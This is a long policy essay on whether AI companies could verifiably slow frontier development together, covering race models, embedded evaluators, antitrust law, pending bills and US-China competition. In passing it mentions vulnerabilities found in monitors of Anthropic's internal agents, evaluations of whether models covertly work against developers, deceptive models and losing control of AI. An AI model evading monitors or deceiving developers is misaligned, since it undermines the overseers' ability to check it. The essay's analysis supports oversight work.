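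Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at $1 - e$, and a disaster at 0, where $e$ stands for enmity. If $e = 0$, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if $e = 1$, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When $\mu$ is large, winning depends more on skill than on taking risks.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $s e$. But the team would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in that case it has added $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

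$$\frac{s e}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad\text{so}\quad s = \frac{\mu}{e n},$$

or $s = 1$ if that fraction is above 1. More teams and more enmity both lead to less safety.

The formulas for the other cases are longer. With $\mu = 2$, they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
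| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when every team knows where it stands. The leader then needs just enough speed to keep the second team from overtaking it, and its safety level is its lead divided by $e$, up to a maximum of 1. With $e = 1$, a leader that is ahead by 1 can be completely safe, while one that is ahead by 0.1 accepts a 90% chance of disaster. Teams that don't know the standings cannot reduce safety in response to a close race.

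There are exceptions. When skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for all teams to know one another's capabilities than for each to know only its own. Adding teams can also lower the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

Verification is awkward because an inspection that shows whether a rival is complying may also show how far ahead it is. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before is useful to the public, but competitors can also infer from it that they may be falling behind. Evaluators could avoid some of this by reporting only whether a company had stayed within a limit.

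The result doesn't support secrecy in general, because the model describes a race without an agreement, and Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can get in the way of the trust needed to reach one. The model's teams also race only once, for a prize that goes to a single winner, and consider a disaster no worse than losing to a hated rival. Companies that fear a disaster more than losing would take fewer risks.

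### What an embedded evaluator can see

Until recently, most outside evaluators tested a nearly finished model through an external interface. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

An evaluator inside the company can draw on more evidence. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) list monitoring systems, training environments, unreleased models, agents' logs and incident reports, as well as interviews and messages with staff. They want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar work, and to receive anything else they ask for unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse.

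Even a small team can find flaws by testing a developer's safeguards. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities that nobody had known about.

To check a pacing agreement, evaluators would need access logs to see whether researchers had used a new model during its waiting period. They would also need records from the computing clusters to see when a large training run began and how much computing power went to capabilities research. Charnock and colleagues mention pacing only as a possible later use of embedded evaluators, and want the evaluators to start with monitoring, security controls and alignment. Developers may also resist checks on computing power, as Anthropic dropped that part of METR's autumn assessment.

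### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But US law gives bank examiners a right to inspect, so a bank can't make them leave, and their agencies can order it to stop an unsafe practice.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic wants it to. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those people. Some of these ties are close enough that an accountant who had them might have to withdraw from an audit.

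Gyges is right that METR lacks a regulator's authority, but how much this matters depends on the company. A company that only needs assurance about its rival can act on a published report, even if the evaluator cannot punish anyone. If a company would race whenever it would benefit, a regulator has to be able to stop it. METR's lack of independence is a problem in both cases, because a report reassures a rival only if the rival trusts the evaluator.

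Legal authority isn't always enough either. Federal Reserve supervisors found serious weaknesses in Silicon Valley Bank's risk management but didn't make the bank fix them before it failed in 2023. Nuclear power is a somewhat closer model for continuous checking. US regulators have kept full-time resident inspectors at every plant since 1978, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026).

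### What Anthropic and OpenAI have put in place

Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators are supposed to see that information and give the public their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

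*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). For its November review, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment of research acceleration but got free use of Anthropic's models, which it mostly used to analyse data.

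This arrangement soon limited what a British parliamentary committee could learn. The committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. On 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

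Rivals in a pacing agreement, like the committee, would have to rely on METR's word, much as investors rely on an auditor's opinion without seeing a company's invoices. Investors can do this partly because the law sets rules for auditors' independence, but no comparable rules exist yet for METR.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower than the employee-like access that Altman promised in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, each with its own task:

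| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months |
| METR | Look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own tests of alignment | Six weeks, starting in early December |
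| Goodfire | Analyse what happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

(Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards.)

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refuses. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. This limit on publishing would be a serious problem under a pacing agreement, because the models that most affect the pace of research are often unreleased.

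Apollo Research can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). But according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), it can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

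OpenAI also restricts evaluators' contact with its employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a broken agreement is therefore unlikely to go to Apollo first. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to talk to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

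Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's September promise, though it plausibly meets OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord. He thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work for OpenAI than a check on it. These projects are pilots, and OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow theirs with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

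Some caution about trade secrets is understandable. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that the US drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s for the same reason. METR now has access to both Anthropic and OpenAI, so each has to trust METR not to reveal its progress to the other. Charnock and colleagues suggest contractual cooling-off periods and limits on what evaluators can take offsite.

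### What a company could still hide

A company would struggle to hide a frontier training run from people who work in its offices, because the run occupies a huge number of chips for a long time and many employees know about it.

Research on new algorithms is much easier to hide. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from research that used less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Nobody can reliably find every group of eight chips in the world, and a frontier developer could run an experiment of that size on a small part of its own cluster without anyone noticing.

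Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a company eventually has to test them at a scale that evaluators can more easily detect. But it could collect ideas quietly during a slowdown and test them after it ended.

Anthropic's waiting period exempts safety work, so a company could also label capabilities research as safety work. An evaluator could read every log and still not know how to classify an experiment. Work that a company moves to another firm's computers wouldn't appear in the logs.

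A developer that secretly breaks an agreement risks being exposed by its own staff. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers worldwide are relevant to frontier development, and a secret project would need some of them to keep quiet. Financial rewards can encourage them to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests that five or more employees from different divisions regularly attest that their company isn't doing forbidden research. Coordinating a lie among five people who don't work together is harder than finding one person willing to sign a false statement.

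This protection weakens as AI agents take over research, because fewer people at a company then need to know what it is doing. Agents leave detailed records, but these help evaluators only if the company hands over all of them.

Evaluators could also check whether a new model is much more capable than its declared methods and computing power would explain. If it is, the company probably did something it hasn't declared. For now, this test could prompt an investigation but is unlikely to settle one, because even honest developers find it hard to predict how capable a model will be.

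An agreement about large training runs would therefore be easier to check than one about research. A waiting period falls in between, because access logs can show who used a model but not always what they used it for.

### Companies outside the agreement

Even perfect verification covers only the companies that have agreed to it. Zuckerberg wants each company to set its own pace, so Meta may well stay out of a voluntary slowdown. In the two-company game, if one company races, the other can lower the chance of catastrophe only from 20% to 18% by holding back, and its own share of the prize falls from 50 to 20. If the loss from a catastrophe is 300, the second company would race as well.

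The game exaggerates the problem if the outsider is well behind. A leader can then slow down for a while without losing its place, and the outsider's weaker models are probably less dangerous in the meantime.

Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculates from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

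If developers inside an agreement halved their pace while everyone else continued at full speed, a three-month gap would close in six months, and the gap in cybersecurity in 12 to 14. In general, a gap of $g$ months closes after

$$\frac{g}{1-v}$$

months, where $v$ is the insiders' pace as a share of the outsiders'. A milder slowdown to 80% of the old pace would preserve some of the three-month lead for 15 months.

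These estimates are probably somewhat pessimistic. The leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so their real lead is larger. Followers also learn from leaders, by studying published results or training on the output of the leaders' models, so they would have less to learn from if the leaders slowed down. But a slowdown that only delayed releases would let open-weight models catch up with the public models without slowing the leaders' internal research.

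Nobody can recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so an agreement can only persuade or require developers to hold back future ones. Because many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, this would require cooperation between states as well as companies.

### Two pauses in biology

Scientists have paused dangerous research before. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One worry was that someone might create bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried genes from tumour viruses. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments.

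As far as anyone knows, researchers respected the pause, although nobody inspected their laboratories. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976 for the research it funded. A violation came to light the next year, when several laboratories were racing to clone the insulin gene. A group at the University of California, San Francisco, had used a carrier for the DNA before NIH certified it.

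The second pause began in January 2012, after groups in Rotterdam and Wisconsin made H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. Thirty-nine flu researchers, including the heads of both groups, announced they would stop such work for 60 days so governments and the public could discuss it. The pause lasted about a year. When it ended, researchers in countries that had not yet settled their rules, including the United States, were still supposed to wait.

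These cases show that competing experts can stop work voluntarily and later resume it, even when a short pause becomes a longer one. But the biologists had several advantages over AI companies. They paused only a few kinds of experiment, while the rest of their field carried on. Only a small number of laboratories could do the work, and most depended on public funding that a government could withdraw.

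A biologist also had little to gain by cheating, since scientific credit comes mainly from publishing, and publishing a forbidden experiment would reveal the violation. But an AI company can profit from a better training method for years without telling anyone. In this respect, the race to clone insulin, which had commercial value, is a closer precedent than the pause itself.

### How earlier AI pledges have held up

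AI companies have made several promises to hold back, with mixed results. In September 2023, Anthropic promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures. It took the policy seriously enough to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter protections before it was sure the model needed them. But in February 2026 it dropped the unconditional promise to pause, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

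In April 2025, OpenAI had added a similar provision to its Preparedness Framework, which allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Both changes are equally consistent with a company that would slow down if it were sure its rivals would too and a company that wants to race and needs an excuse. Either way, a pledge that depends on what rivals do offers little protection when nobody can check on them.

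In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Several of them missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing those thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds and can change them, so it can keep the promise without slowing down.

Promises about resources have fared no better. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence. Less than a year later it disbanded the team responsible, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share.

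The training delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026 are a better sign, but each company chose the length of its own delay, and neither needed a rival's permission to resume. Anthropic's promise to extend its delay beyond January if necessary will be a fairly good test of a voluntary pledge, particularly if the evaluators in its offices can report what progress it has made and whether it waited.

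## Competition law and the question of who sets the pace

The features that would make rivals keep a pacing agreement could also make the agreement illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US rule on agreements between competitors, makes every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade" illegal.

Read literally, a ban on agreements that restrain trade would outlaw ordinary business, because every contract restrains someone. Courts therefore condemn some kinds of agreement between competitors outright, without considering any justification. These are illegal *per se*. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", by whether they promote or suppress competition. If three bakeries agree to bake fewer loaves, a court will probably condemn the agreement outright. If they share the cost of research into safer ovens, it will look at the effects.

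A pacing agreement looks like an agreement to restrict output. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court might condemn a joint pause outright, because the companies would be promising one another to hold back their products. A plaintiff has to prove that the companies agreed, and inspections, duties to notify rivals and penalties for cheating would all help to do so. A loose understanding that nobody can check would be easier to defend in court, but companies would have less reason to keep it.

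In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Offering to slow down if rivals do comes closer to proposing a deal than slowing down regardless of what they do, which involves no agreement. But a worried company needs this kind of assurance from its rivals.

### The engineers who banned bidding

In 1978, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a safety defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The Society's code of ethics forbade its 69,000 members to bid against one another on price. Clients had to choose an engineer by background and reputation before discussing fees. The Society argued that competitive bidding would tempt engineers to do cheap, inferior work that endangered the public.

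The trial court had not examined whether bidding led to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court held that it didn't need to. Under the rule of reason, courts consider an agreement's effect on competition, so defendants can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The Court called the Society's defense "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It also refused to make an exception for dangerous products, since badly made cars, drugs, food and countless other things can hurt people. An industry that wants an exemption has to ask Congress, which has granted exemptions to farm cooperatives and insurers, among others.

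AI companies that defended a slowdown by saying that competition leads to unsafe systems would make almost the same argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to them, because the risks of AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people who aren't the companies' customers. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who didn't hire the engineer, so the two cases differ mainly in scale.

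An agreement to stop work only on models that fail a particular test might fare better in court than the engineers' ban because it would be much narrower. The ban covered simple and complex projects alike, and Justice Harry Blackmun, who agreed with the result, called it "grossly overbroad". He would have left open whether courts could ever consider benefits other than increased competition when judging a profession's rules. Still, a company that relied on this argument would be taking a risk, because it rests on a separate opinion from 1978, not the majority's.

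The ruling still allowed individual engineers to refuse to compete on price, and the government said the ruling didn't stop engineers from lobbying. By the same reasoning, an AI company can slow down on its own, and all AI companies can ask Congress to limit the pace of development.

### What competitors can do together

Sharing safety findings, adopting common tests and agreeing on a pace carry very different legal risks. The table mostly follows the analysis in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025).

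| What the companies do | Likely treatment by a court | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each slows down on its own | There is no agreement to judge | Low |
| They tell one another about incidents and safety methods | Rule of reason | Low, unless they also reveal prices or release plans |
| They test one another's models or design common tests | Rule of reason | Low |
| They hire the same auditor, and all pause if one model fails | Uncertain | Substantial |
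| They agree on a pause or a common pace | Possible outright condemnation | High |
| They obey a law that sets the pace | No conspiracy | Very low |

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Sharing findings about unreleased models is more sensitive, because a warning that a new training method makes models deceptive also reveals to rivals that the method exists. If the warning suggests when the model will come out, rivals could use it to time their own releases.

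Common tests are fairly safe under competition law as long as each company decides for itself how to respond to the results. If the companies agree not to release models that fail, their agreement limits output. Pachocki's safety bar would therefore be legally risky as a private agreement, though lawful if a government imposed it.

With a shared auditor, one company's failed test stops the others' work. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests would let the companies argue for the rule of reason, by analogy with sports leagues, whose teams must agree on the rules of the game to have any games to sell. The analogy seems weak for AI, because companies already sell models without agreeing on how fast to develop them.

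### Existing legal routes

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. One route is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, under which courts judge research joint ventures and standards bodies by the rule of reason. Those that notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. Joint work on safety tests would probably qualify.

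But the Act excludes agreements that restrict how participants market or provide their products, so it may not cover a pause. Felstead suggests amending the Act to allow pauses that respond to specific dangers, if the process is transparent, has a time limit and is open to review.

Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a "business review letter", which explains how the department would probably respond. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares responsibility for enforcing antitrust law, gives advisory opinions. In December 2024, the two agencies withdrew the general guidelines on cooperation between competitors that had been in place since 2000. They have since opened an inquiry into new guidelines, and several respondents have asked for protection for AI safety work.

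Guidance is quicker than legislation but protects companies less. A new administration can change it, and it doesn't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued in federal court in California. They allege that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

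Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint, which contains no leaked documents, treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' public replies as acceptance. Amodei wrote that the government should mediate or at least enable talks between the companies, and would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption (legal permission for agreements that competition law might otherwise forbid). The next day, Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

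The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver shows that the companies knew the legal risk, and that going ahead without one shows intent. Whether they are right depends on what the companies were working on. Altman was probably right that the companies needed no waiver if they were working on common tests or ways to give evaluators access, but he was taking a considerable risk if they were working on a common pace of development.

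The plaintiffs also have to show that the companies reached an agreement. Several executives endorsed pacing, but none of the companies publicly accepted a common limit, and courts have held that competitors do not break Section 1 merely by behaving alike. The September endorsements are weak safety commitments because they are vague, and that vagueness is therefore one of the companies' best defenses. There was no sign of a ruling by early December.

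Damages alone might not deter the largest companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 million subscribers each pay $240 a year and a slowdown makes the service 5% less valuable. They would lose $240 million a year, which the court would triple to $720 million. A company worth $2 trillion could afford that. But the plaintiffs also want an injunction, which could forbid the slowdown. Felstead adds that a company's lawyers would have to expect years of litigation, more class actions and lawsuits by states.

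The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-making companies control its safety. He and Amodei both fear losing control of AI, but Rowley doesn't want the companies to settle the terms among themselves.

### The response to the waiver request

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill earlier in 2026. But Congress had not enacted any exemption when the subscribers sued.

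The Trump administration has been hostile to the idea. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. (A moat is a business advantage that keeps competitors out.) FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

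The two requests are compatible, since a company could sincerely want a law and also want permission to coordinate until it passes. But a broad exemption for a slowdown goes well beyond Amodei's narrow waiver for conversations. Much of what companies would discuss under a narrow waiver is probably legal already. They would most need an exemption to agree on a common pace of development, but that is also the exemption the public has most reason to refuse.

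Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that in April the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, warned AI companies not to break the rules on sharing information and collaborating. In March, a White House economic adviser, Ryan Baasch, had called it "a blessing" that companies' models overtook one another every week (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026)). Advocates of pacing consider this rivalry a large part of the danger.

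In November, a business group asked antitrust experts whether AI companies need special protection to slow down together for safety. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many would welcome guidance, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One expert noted that industries have a long history of using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another argued that the engineers' case may prevent agencies from trading competition for safety at all. A third wanted the government to regulate AI in advance, arguing that the major developers had proved they lacked the incentives to keep it safe.

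### Whether pacing would protect the leaders

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a "ruse" and proposes its own structure for safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes the same charge from the right, comparing Amodei's proposals to an approval process that drug companies design to be so onerous that cheaper generics never reach the market.

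A slowdown could benefit the leading companies even if they are sincere. Suppose each spends $10 billion on a new model every six months. If they all agree to release one a year, each saves $10 billion a year and none loses customers to a rival with a newer model, while subscribers pay the same price for older models. Such agreements are suspect under antitrust law because the companies benefit whatever their motives.

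Amodei replied in August to earlier accusations of this kind, saying that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and help their smaller competitors (Fortune, 2026). In his post, archived by The Code, he cites SB 53, a California law that exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He would also adjust the pace of only the very best models and not restrict companies that are catching up.

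A limit of that kind would let followers close the gap, so it would give the leader little protection from competition. But it would also apply to any follower that caught up, so rivals could match the leader but would find it hard to overtake. Paying for tests and evaluators also takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.5% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in revenue and 10% at one with $500 million.

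Karpf thinks Amodei believes what he says, but would still not let him or the industry shape the rules. He argues that Amodei's concern comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he wasn't worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. He also argues that Anthropic would revise its proposals if they got in its way. Anthropic's retreat in February from its unconditional promise to pause is some evidence for this.

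Karpf also doubts that evaluators inside a company can stay independent. He argues that evaluators who earn as much as the company's employees are probably funded by people with money in AI, and that those who earn a fifth as much will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed. Like former FTC chair Lina Khan, he wants the FTC to enforce the law more aggressively against AI companies.

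Karpf is less fair when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In June, Amodei had already proposed letting the government block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), and his November essay outlined a federal law. Karpf's narrower complaint, that Anthropic wants everyone to follow practices it has already adopted, has some merit. A company that helps write the rules will find them easier to follow, which is a good reason for someone else to write them.

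### Three bills in Congress

If Congress set the pace, companies would not need an agreement that might be illegal, and elected representatives could choose limits that the companies dislike. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution, though in June nothing suggested it was imminent.

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

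| Proposal | What distinguishes it | How it could affect the pace |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan (revised version) | No binding federal safety standards | By blocking particular models |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Companies need approval before they release an advanced model | By delaying releases |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators work inside companies, and developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties | By limiting how fast capabilities grow, if the government chooses to |

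Because the FRONTIER Act sets no binding standards, companies that wanted a common standard would still have to agree on it themselves and accept the legal risk. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement applies to release, so it would not by itself cover models a company uses only internally.

Only the SAFE AI Act would explicitly let the government set a speed limit. It also partly answers Karpf, since the government would choose the evaluators and companies couldn't send them away. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. In September 2026, Amodei already feared that dangerous groups of agents were 6 to 12 months away.

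President Trump could also veto any of the three. On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

Public authority also has weaknesses. Government evaluators usually earn less than people at AI companies, so they too may hope for a job at the company they are inspecting. The regulator would also depend on companies for much of its information. But the public can read a law, challenge a regulator's decision in court and vote out the people responsible, none of which it can do with a private agreement.

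### A lawsuit to stop frontier development

Rather than wait for Congress, nonprofits including the consumer group Public Citizen sued in San Francisco on 12 November to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

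Four of the five companies therefore face one lawsuit for allegedly agreeing to slow down and another for continuing development. The two claims are legally compatible because a company can stop without agreeing with its competitors to do so. Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown and is a defendant only in the second case.

A court order would bind the companies without any agreement between them. But a judge, without the technical staff that a regulator could hire, would have to decide which models count as the most advanced and what would justify lifting the order. Many judges would probably prefer to leave such decisions to legislators, as the Supreme Court did in 1978. Even if the nonprofits won, the order would cover only the companies they sued, and other developers, including those abroad, could continue.

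## Can the United States and China pace development together?

No American law or court order can slow a developer in China. If every leading American company slowed down and no Chinese company did, Chinese developers would still reach dangerous capabilities on the same date, perhaps with less care than the Americans would have taken, and China's military would get the results first. The world would still risk losing control of AI, and the United States would have given up its lead.

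President Trump made this objection the day after Amodei's September essay. He said the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". He also thought winning would help address the technology's risks, according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026). Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Outside government, Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

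In a passage that Bauschard (2026) quotes in *The Race to What?*, Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He expects projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party to take the alignment risks that American companies are trying to avoid. If they get through safely, he fears that China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore wants any slowdown among American companies to be "limited by the lead" they hold over China.

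If the American lead over China is three months, as benchmark scores for open-weight models suggest, American companies can slow down by only three months in total before they lose it. Even if unreleased models make the real lead twice as long, most of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would have to come from an agreement with China.

Bauschard asks what the leading country is ahead in. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and trained engineers. By available estimates, the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China. A few months' advantage on benchmarks matters much less than a system that could disable the other side's weapons. The objection is strongest if AI will provide such a system, but racing is also most dangerous in that case.

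### A race that defeats its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts, for the sake of argument, the assumptions of people who want a crash programme like the one that built the atomic bomb. These are that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about their own survival. The paper then argues that a state racing under these assumptions would face three dangers in turn.

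The rival might attack before the project is finished. A decisive advantage would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, so a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might bomb or hack the data centres. A project that large is unlikely to stay secret. If the rival can steal the research, it will keep pace and racing will produce no lead, but if it can't, it has more reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

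Even if nobody attacks, the state has to control what it builds. An advantage over every other army and AI system probably requires a very sudden jump in capability, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. If the state does keep control, the few people who command the system will have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, so an American victory could end the democracy it was meant to protect.

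Katzke and Futerman illustrate the choice with an example. The United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers equally bad. A government that cares only about survival will build, because 10% is less than 20%. But it will hold back if it can get its estimate for China below 10%. Suppose inspectors would find a secret Chinese project 60% of the time, and they look and find nothing. The estimate falls to

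$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.4}{0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8} \approx 9\%,$$

so even this mediocre inspection is just good enough.

The result depends heavily on how dangerous the government thinks its own project is. If it puts the risk of losing control at 1%, inspectors must catch about 96% of secret projects before holding back makes sense. Trump has said that people who warn about AI are "bringing up things that won't happen". A president who believes that would need almost perfect verification, and might not want an agreement even then.

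Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice if the other state is more than 1/9 (about 11%) likely to do the same. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence.

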